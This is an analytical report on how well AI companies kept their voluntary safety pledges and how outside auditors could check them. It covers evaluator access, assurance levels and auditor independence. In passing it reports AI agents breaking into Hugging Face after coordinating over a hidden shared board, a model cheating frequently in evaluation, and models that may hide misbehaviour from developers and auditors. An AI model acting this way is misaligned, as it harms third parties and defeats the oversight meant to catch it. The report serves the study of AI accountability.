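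This method keeps some parts of the seventh commitment and loses others. In the commitment's title, companies pledge to prioritise research on risks to society, "including on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, and protecting privacy". In the text below it, they also pledge to empower their trust and safety teams, advance safety research and privacy, protect children and work to manage the risks of AI. Wang and colleagues turned this into four questions about whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, takes steps to advance privacy and takes steps to protect children. None of the questions mentions bias and discrimination or work to manage the risks of AI.

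These questions cover four of the actions the companies named, and two people with the same documents could probably agree on most of the answers. But bias and discrimination, which the title mentions first, have no indicator of their own. The promise to manage risks has none either, perhaps because almost anything would count as keeping it. The word "prioritize" is also missing, so a company that spends 1 percent of its research budget on safety can get the same point as one that spends 20 percent, if both document their work well enough.

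The split also determines how much each promise counts. Public reporting is worth 7 of the 30 points, and testing only 3. A company with thorough documentation and mediocre testing can therefore score higher than one with the opposite strengths. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no scores are reductive, and published the underlying information so that others could weigh it differently.

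### The scores

The average score was 53 percent in the full version of the paper by Wang and colleagues and 52 percent in the abstract on the conference's website. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points. Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off date. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, and each scored at least 60 percent.

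The companies did by far the worst on security. They averaged 17 percent, or about 8 of 48 possible points combined. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all of those points, and the other 11 companies scored zero.

Some of these zeros matter less than others because several of the 11 companies, such as Salesforce and Palantir, mostly sell software built on other companies' models and have few valuable parameters to steal. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend writing separate commitments for different kinds of company. Meta is a harder case because it published the parameters of its main models at the time but still had unreleased models to protect from theft.

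### What a score of zero means

The study's main weakness is that it gives a zero to a company that protects its models very well but tells nobody how, the same score as a company that leaves them unprotected. This problem is worst for security, where publishing the details could help a thief. The sixth commitment was the only one in which the companies promised to publish what they did.

Wang and colleagues reply that the companies made their promises in public and have often spoken in favour of transparency, so it is fair to judge them on what they disclose. They also think that most companies could reveal more without harming their security or profits. This is partly convincing, since a company could say that it has a programme for detecting disloyal employees without explaining how the programme works. But the scores still measure only how much of the pledge a company can be shown to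 have kept, and it may have kept more.

However, secrecy about security cannot explain most of the missing points, because the average would rise only to about 57 percent without the three security indicators.

The team may also have judged some companies too favourably, because it accepted their own documents as evidence, and a document can make a programme sound better than it is. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signatures, gives an example from the fourth commitment. Google, Microsoft and Meta all ran *bug bounties*, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, but they excluded jailbreaks, which are among the most important weaknesses in a language model. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, thought that even such a programme "arguably complies with the commitment",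 because the commitment's wording was so vague.

Outsiders could more easily catch a company falling short where the wording was specific. The pledge mentioned testing whether a model can copy itself, and Stein-Perlman found no sign that Microsoft or Meta ran such tests. Meta admitted it had no specific test for self-replication, but said it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be an early sign of the same ability.

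Even a perfect score would not prove that the pledge had changed what a company did. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House to do such testing. Wang and colleagues want future signatories to report within about six months what they have done for each commitment, partly to show whether they would have done it anyway.

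### Seoul and the promise to publish a framework

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories came from more countries than the White House group. They included the leading American developers, among them xAI, as well as Mistral, the South Korean companies Naver and Samsung, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, did not sign.

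Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below these thresholds. The companies chose their own thresholds, and there was no penalty for failing to publish a framework.

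By March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, so at most 60 percent were on time. These are the 12 frameworks that METR compared. xAI's framework was only a draft that applied to future models. The company promised a final version within three months but took six. The eight signatories without a framework were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu AI, 01.AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

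At least one of these frameworks was still missing more than a year later. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Z.ai had not published one by the summer of 2026. The institute also urged Mistral to publish a full framework. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires it to write a framework but lets companies share much of the content only with the AI Office.

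Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks when they signed, so the Seoul pledge can account for nine others at most. This is still the clearest effect that any of the four pledges has had. Before Seoul, it was normal for a company to have no framework. The pledge set a deadline, which let anyone list the companies that missed it, and several companies published their frameworks in the last days before the deadline.

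The five frameworks without conditions for halting development fell short of the Seoul pledge, in which the companies promised to stop if they could not control the risk. Some companies that did set such conditions have since relaxed them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

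The Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors do. A company accused of breaking its promise could reply that none of its models has crossed an intolerable threshold. This is hard to refute, because the same company sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, though some later reports give Musk's company as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which were in the first group in 2023, are not on the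 list.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the main passages. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

- "robust internal controls" that monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangers from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks whether these controls are "operating as intended" and has any problems fixed
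- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The Accord's most specific promise is in the first layer, where each company pledges to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." An outsider who knew the facts could usually tell whether a company had kept this promise. If the Accord had been in force in July, OpenAI would have broken this promise when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic would have broken it too.

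The phrase "operating as intended" is much weaker, because each company decides what it intends. If a company designs a monitor to catch half of its models' attempts to break into other systems, and the monitor catches half, the auditor would have to report that it works as intended. A rival that aims for 99 percent and reaches 95 would get a worse report, although its monitor is far better.

The Accord also commits companies to less openness than the 2023 pledge did. None of its four layers requires a company to publish anything, and the auditors report to the board. Nobody could repeat Wang and colleagues' study for these promises unless the companies chose to release the results.

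The four layers had no deadlines until the 3 December meeting, which gave the companies until the end of 2026 to hire auditors and until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord neither names a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. If they use these meetings to define what a monitor must be able to detect, the second and third layers will become much more useful.

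A company that breaks the Accord faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Until that happens, a court could use the Accord mainly as evidence of what a company had told the public, much as California is using OpenAI's assurances against the company.

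### The Paris Call of November 2026

Six weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 politicians, executives and researchers, some by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which the Government of the Netherlands published as the Paris Declaration.

Sources differ on who signed. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) cites a Canadian government list of six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations also signed. The Dutch version lists nine governments and nine companies. The other three governments may be Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, which also took part in the meeting. The text remains open to new signatures, so the list may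 keep changing.

The US Treasury secretary attended, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Some of the companies that signed have little to do with the dangers the text describes. Black Forest Labs makes image generators and Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, so neither is likely to build a model that could escape human control.

According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the developers promised to publish their models' abilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts test them, have a way to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Everyone involved will work on a common framework for testing models, with particular attention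 to weapons, hacking and loss of control.

The EU's Code of Practice already commits Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI to much of this, including outside testing and reporting serious incidents within days. The most useful addition may be a public collection of test results in a standardised format. Under the Code, companies send most such results to the AI Office, where customers and rival companies cannot see them. But the signatories will publish only "non-sensitive" results, and a company could be tempted to treat an embarrassing result as sensitive.

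The French government's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out. A signatory that has published nothing by the end of 2027 could therefore still claim to be working on its pledge. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

The Accord and the Paris Call also treat responsibility differently. Under the Accord, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The Paris Call says that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks". OpenAI and Anthropic could sign both without contradicting themselves, because a company can look after its own models and still need help with dangers that spread from one company to another. Only the Paris Call commits governments to act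 on those dangers.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, rates companies' safety practices, whether or not the companies promised them. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, the institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded the companies in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

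| Company | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

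The grades depend heavily on judgement, because the experts had no formula for turning the evidence into a grade and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

Small differences between companies therefore mean very little. A C+ requires 2.3 points, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02. If one of the seven experts had graded OpenAI one step higher in every area, it would have scored at least 2.32 and kept its C+. Larger gaps are more reliable. Even if one expert had lowered Google DeepMind from the best possible grade to the worst, it would have lost only 0.61 points and stayed ahead of Meta.

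The choice of indicators also involves judgement. One of the 37 is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The five companies that did took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but their answers also gave the experts more to reward. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public supports it. Even a careful company could hardly sign this if it openly wants to build superintelligence.

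OpenAI does much worse in the index than in Wang and colleagues' study, where it scored 83 percent. The evidence is about 18 months apart, but the difference probably has more to do with what the two measure. OpenAI could get full marks from Wang and colleagues for testing its models before release, while the seven experts could accept that it did so and still think the tests were too weak. The experts were most critical of companies' plans for keeping control of very advanced AI, for which no company got more than a D+.

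### Which promises companies kept

Companies were most reliable when they had promised a specific document by a specific date. Nine of the 20 Seoul signatories published a framework for the first time, though at least eight signatories missed the deadline. Publishing a framework requires little of a company, and everyone can see whether it has done so. A company that doesn't publish one gains almost nothing over its rivals, so the temptation to defect, as in the prisoner's dilemma, is weak.

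Companies often did the minimum when a promise was vague. For example, a bug bounty that excludes jailbreaks fits the wording as well as one that includes them, and it is cheaper to run. The record on security is mostly unknown. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the 11 that scored zero broke their promise or kept it without disclosing that they had.

The promise to stop had the worst record. Stopping is expensive, and it helps rivals most when a company is close to releasing its best model. Several companies weakened the promise before any of them had had to give up a model because of it. OpenAI's pause on Astra and Anthropic's delay of its next model show that companies do sometimes slow down, but their joint pledges would have been little help in predicting which company would do so, when, or for how long.

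Companies tend to keep promises like the Accord's deadline for hiring auditors. On 1 January 2027, anyone will be able to ask the six companies who their auditors are. Checking whether their models "do not hack" will be much harder, because outsiders will often learn of a break-in only if the victim notices it or the company reports it.

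## Who audits the companies, with what access and independence

An auditor's name is of little use to outsiders unless they also know what the auditor could see, who chose and paid it, and whether it could publish a finding that the company disliked.

### What an auditor has to see

Suppose a company reports that its new model completed the simulated network attack once in 93 runs, which is within the limit. Someone with only the report must trust that number. An outside tester with access to the released model can repeat the runs, but the product's safeguards may block the attack, in which case the tester learns little about what the model could do for someone who got around them. Neither can find out whether the company abandoned an earlier batch of runs with five successes, whether its own engineers use a stronger version, or whether a manager overruled staff who wanted to wait. To answer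 these questions, an auditor needs the records of every run, access to the unreleased versions, the notes from the release meeting, and interviews with the people who attended.

An auditor can still assess one model correctly but misjudge the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor might examine the best-known product while a version made for a single customer has weaker safeguards. The company might give the model a new tool a week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still help with an attack if other software splits the work into steps that look harmless. A product's safeguards also do little good if a thief can copy the model's parameters from the computers that trained it.

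Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. Hardware records can be useful because a large amount of unaccounted-for computing power may point to an undisclosed training run.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ a lot in how much confidence they justify, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

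| Level | Length and cost | Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one model, with safeguards on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take great skill to bring out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
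| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the inner workings of key models; samples of training records; records of decisions; staff in several departments | Careless practices; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, relevant staff and safety-related internal messages; continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
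| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, even by a company with great resources | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that the company's own test results were accurate and that it followed its release rule. A safety standard needs this second conclusion, because knowing whether a model is dangerous doesn't establish whether the company followed its rule.

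AAL-2 still depends on samples. Suppose a company ran 40 safety tests and misreported two of them. If an auditor repeats eight of the 40, chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one misreported test is 36 percent. The auditor would have to repeat 12 for a better than even chance. At 36 percent, a penalty would have to be almost three times what the company gained by misreporting in order to deter it. An auditor can improve these odds by concentrating on the tests that mattered most for the release.

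AAL-4 is for situations in which nobody trusts the company at all. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement with each other.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at AAL-1 and counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. Most outside evaluators had no better access than an ordinary customer. The paper recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of 2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, if companies and funders invested enough. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work if companies followed this advice, but these authors also know better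 than most people what companies let evaluators see.

### Testing by permission

Before the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators mostly worked on terms the company set for each project. METR (2025) reviewed the experiments OpenAI used to judge whether criminals could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b for dangerous purposes. METR made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI's guidelines determined which ones were in scope, and METR had to submit its post to the company for approval.

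OpenAI gave METR much better access for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without safeguards and the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve what METR published. They evidently didn't block everything embarrassing, since the post described the model's frequent cheating, but readers can't tell whether they blocked anything else.

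After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated inside OpenAI. They initially had two days on site, and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Six days is very short for an attack that involved about 700 agents and tens of thousands of messages. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers.

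### The agreements of autumn 2026

On 12 September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" too. Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October and OpenAI on 16 November. Besides METR and Apollo, the evaluators include SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats; Transluce, a research lab that studies how AI systems behave; and Goodfire, a company that specialises in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model.

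| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Limited to this review | Anthropic's approval needed |
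| OpenAI: Apollo | Whether models secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Versions of the model saved during the run, with samples of its work and monitoring records | Under OpenAI's general rules for its assessors |
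| OpenAI: Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests of model behaviour are good enough | Six weeks; selected models, test results, safety case documents and staff | Nothing public about models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Anthropic's agreement with METR is the strongest of these. METR's staff have desks and company computers at Anthropic, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague. METR's staff cannot see customer data, legally protected communications or the design of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that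 if METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

These terms followed negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, for example, is in the lowest of three tiers, though Anthropic says it will consider giving it more access after the current review.

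OpenAI's agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. The four assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's reply that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That would be a reasonable answer if Altman had promised only a pilot.

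Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can withhold information for security reasons, to protect its intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically difficult. It agreed not to withhold anything just because it looks bad, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

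Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two days during training. If Apollo has the system's records, it can check them and publish the finding. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only the refusal and how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would know that information was missing, but not whether monitoring had been off for two days or there had been a minor misunderstanding.

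thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements as a first step but thinks they do not meet Altman's commitment. Three former OpenAI safety researchers agree with him that they do not. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, although Altman had already publicly promised far more.

By the standards of Brundage and colleagues, METR's work at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2, and in some respects goes beyond it. Apollo's is between AAL-1 and AAL-2, because its access is deep but covers only agreed models, periods and questions. Transluce's six-week assessment is closer to AAL-1. In September, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommended that such assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months. OpenAI's agreements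 with Apollo and Transluce have end dates, although OpenAI plans a second assessment with Transluce, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027.

### Audits or research

Most of this work is research rather than an audit against a standard. OpenAI described its earlier outside testing as "open-ended", with each team using its own methods. The new agreements are more structured, and Apollo will examine four specific claims, including that training did not reward models for working against the company. But the claims have no agreed pass mark. If Apollo finds that training rewarded such behaviour in 1 percent of cases, the agreement does not specify whether OpenAI has to change the model.

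thezvi points out that none of the four OpenAI assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. An auditor in the ordinary sense would begin there. METR's agreement with Anthropic does cover the company's practices, but METR decides what to look into and has no common list of requirements to work through.

METR works at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but its different access at each makes the two companies hard to compare. If METR reported 12 serious cases of misbehaviour at OpenAI and 30 at Anthropic, the OpenAI cases would come from one training run, while at Anthropic it could have looked almost anywhere. The higher number might only mean that Anthropic let METR search more widely, and a reader who overlooked this would rate Anthropic lower for being more open.

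Open-ended research can find dangers that no checklist covers. Before July 2026, probably nobody would have written a requirement about hundreds of supposedly isolated test agents exchanging messages on a shared board. Researchers free to follow up anything odd might have found the board before the attack. Brundage and colleagues want a standard process for every audit, but they also want auditors to be free to change methods and widen the scope. An audit team could spend half its time on tests that are the same at every company and half on whatever worries it most. Readers could then compare companies on the common tests and treat the other findings as warnings.

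OpenAI also tried to shape what outsiders look for. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September the company published four areas it wanted assessors to test and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible if a report would help attackers, but it should have a fixed limit. Otherwise, a company could postpone an embarrassing report by fixing the problem slowly.

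### When the company picks the auditor

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient with the client. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress responded by restricting the other services an auditor can sell to a client and by creating a board that sets rules for auditors and inspects their work.

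Brundage and colleagues want similar rules for AI. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and staff should wait before moving between the auditing firm and the company. An auditing firm should also avoid depending on any single client for much of its income. In other fields, the warning level is typically 10 or 15 percent of a firm's yearly fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House Accord, and earned equal fees from them, would get 17 percent of its income from each. It could stay below the warning level by also auditing hospitals, banks or smaller AI developers.

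Who pays for the evaluations at Anthropic and OpenAI is less clear than what access the evaluators get. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be financially independent and to hold no stake in the company, according to Clubic. METR has said in the past that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free computing credits and access to models. OpenAI's announcement includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on waiting periods. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire rejected the idea.

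Refusing money does not make an evaluator fully independent, because it still needs access. If METR published a harsh report and Anthropic ended the agreement, METR would lose its best source of evidence and the public would lose METR's reports. Ending the agreement would make Anthropic look bad, which gives METR some protection, but a less famous evaluator would have less.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

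The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants there had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment they ran on this system with the state's pollution regulator.

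Researchers randomly selected 233 of 473 plants for new rules. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers measured some of the same chimneys and pipes again to check the auditors' readings, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

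Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, so carelessness alone probably doesn't explain them. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules and were more honest under the new ones, so the difference probably came from incentives rather than skill.

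The plants also cut their emissions modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. The regulator was most likely to punish those plants, so they had the most to fear from an honest auditor.

### How far Gujarat resembles frontier AI

The Gujarat experiment shows that auditors hired by the companies they audit can give false reports on a large scale, and that better incentives can change this quickly. There is little reason to think AI auditors are immune, but the size of the effect could be very different. Gujarat's auditors earned low fees and had little reputation to lose, while a well-known research organisation would risk much more by giving a false report about a frontier model.

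Duflo and her colleagues also changed several things at once, so their main comparison doesn't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. This matters for AI because repeat measurements would be harder. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, but most dangers from AI have no such limit, and an honest auditor might not know what to measure. A requirement like the 93-run test would help, because a second team could repeat some of the runs with the same model, tools and budget.

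Random assignment also works best with many auditors. If only five organisations can audit a frontier developer and three already work for it, only two remain to choose from. Even so, drawing one of those two at random would stop the company from choosing the more lenient one.

Central payment would help an evaluator like METR less if it already takes no fee. It depends on the company for access, so it would be helped more by a legal right to enter, which no company could withdraw after a bad report. Gujarat's auditors didn't have this problem because the law required each of these plants to be audited.

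### What the laws and bills would require

American lawmakers have proposed several versions of outside auditing, which differ mainly in who controls the auditor. An early 2025 version of California's Senate Bill 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers could then have used certification as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would have given them strong incentives both to seek a certificate and to look for the most lenient certifier. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval from a certifier that was too lenient, but might not have found out until after an accident.

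Another California bill, Assembly Bill 1405, as passed by the Assembly in 2025, required AI auditors to enrol with the state and gave the public a way to report misconduct. A register would make it easier to notice when the same auditor had approved several models that later caused harm, but a company could still choose a registered auditor that was likely to favour it.

Illinois' Senate Bill 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A fixed schedule keeps a company from skipping the audit in a difficult year. But if the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between two audits. Brundage and colleagues want yearly or half-yearly reviews only for slow-changing matters such as how a company makes decisions. They would add a review after each major release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring for whatever changes daily.

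Auditors also need a standard to check companies against. If they checked only whether a company follows its own safety framework, they would strengthen the incentive that Senate Bill 53 already gives companies to write vague frameworks.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, includes a provision on verification. A federal requirement could give every American developer the same duty and auditors. To add much to the agreements of autumn 2026, the requirement would have to give the verifier access that the company cannot negotiate away.

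The plan that most closely follows the Gujarat findings comes from an expert panel whose recommendations Governor Newsom released on 18 November 2026. The panel wants California to set baseline standards, license auditors and assign them to companies. OpenAI could then not choose its own auditors, and two companies with equally dangerous models would face the same questions. The recommendations are not law, and much would depend on how detailed the standards were. If they required only "appropriate" safeguards, two licensed auditors could still reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence.

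When the state assigns auditors, officials may be under political pressure to protect a large local employer or punish an unpopular one. Choosing at random from the licensed auditors with the right expertise would give officials less opportunity to do either.

### Cost, secrecy and scarce experts

Cost is the weakest objection to audits for the largest companies. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly sales, a $5 million annual audit would cost about two hours of revenue. Small companies far from the frontier should be exempt, because a fixed fee would take a much larger share of their revenue. Delay could cost the large developer much more than the fee. If it lost only a tenth of its sales during a week's wait for the auditor, it would lose about $38 million. Auditors who work inside the company could reduce this loss by examining a model while engineers are still training it.

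Confidentiality is a more serious concern. An auditor who works for several developers could carry one company's methods to another, even unintentionally. Anthropic gives this as its reason for hiding the design of its models from METR. METR has also separated its team at Anthropic from its other researchers, including those who work with the company on different projects. Companies considering a merger use a similar method, letting a small, isolated team see sensitive files that the rest of the buyer's staff cannot.

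Technology may eventually help. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used protected hardware to run an evaluation without revealing their secrets to each other. The trial involved only small systems not in commercial use.

Some information will still be too sensitive to share. When financial auditors cannot get the evidence they need, they qualify their opinion or refuse to give one, and investors treat this as a bad sign. AI auditors could do the same. If OpenAI withheld the training records behind one of Apollo's four claims, Apollo could state that it was unable to confirm the claim, and a regulator could treat the claim as unproven when deciding whether to allow a release.

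The shortage of experts is the hardest problem to solve quickly. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He notes that large banks, Anthropic's comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of experience with them. Krell still prefers six people to none, and wants the number to grow as models become more capable.

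The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, and that companies and evaluators often approach the work differently. Teams of six at each of the six companies in the White House Accord would require only 36 people. But these people would need to understand hacking, biology, model training and company management, and developers can usually pay them far more than a non-profit can.

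A lead auditor could hire specialists for skills they lack, such as a security firm to try to steal the model's parameters and a biologist to judge its answers about pathogens. Security firms already do similar work for banks. Former employees of the developers could help too, although a strict waiting period would exclude many of the people who know the systems best. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting them work on narrow technical questions while someone with no ties to the company leads the audit.

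AI agents can read more documents than a small team of people can, but the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that their agents' analysis was often wrong or overconfident. An auditor who relies on agents therefore has to check a sample of their work by hand. Relying only on the audited company's model would also be unwise, because a model that hides its misbehaviour from its developer might also hide it from the auditor.
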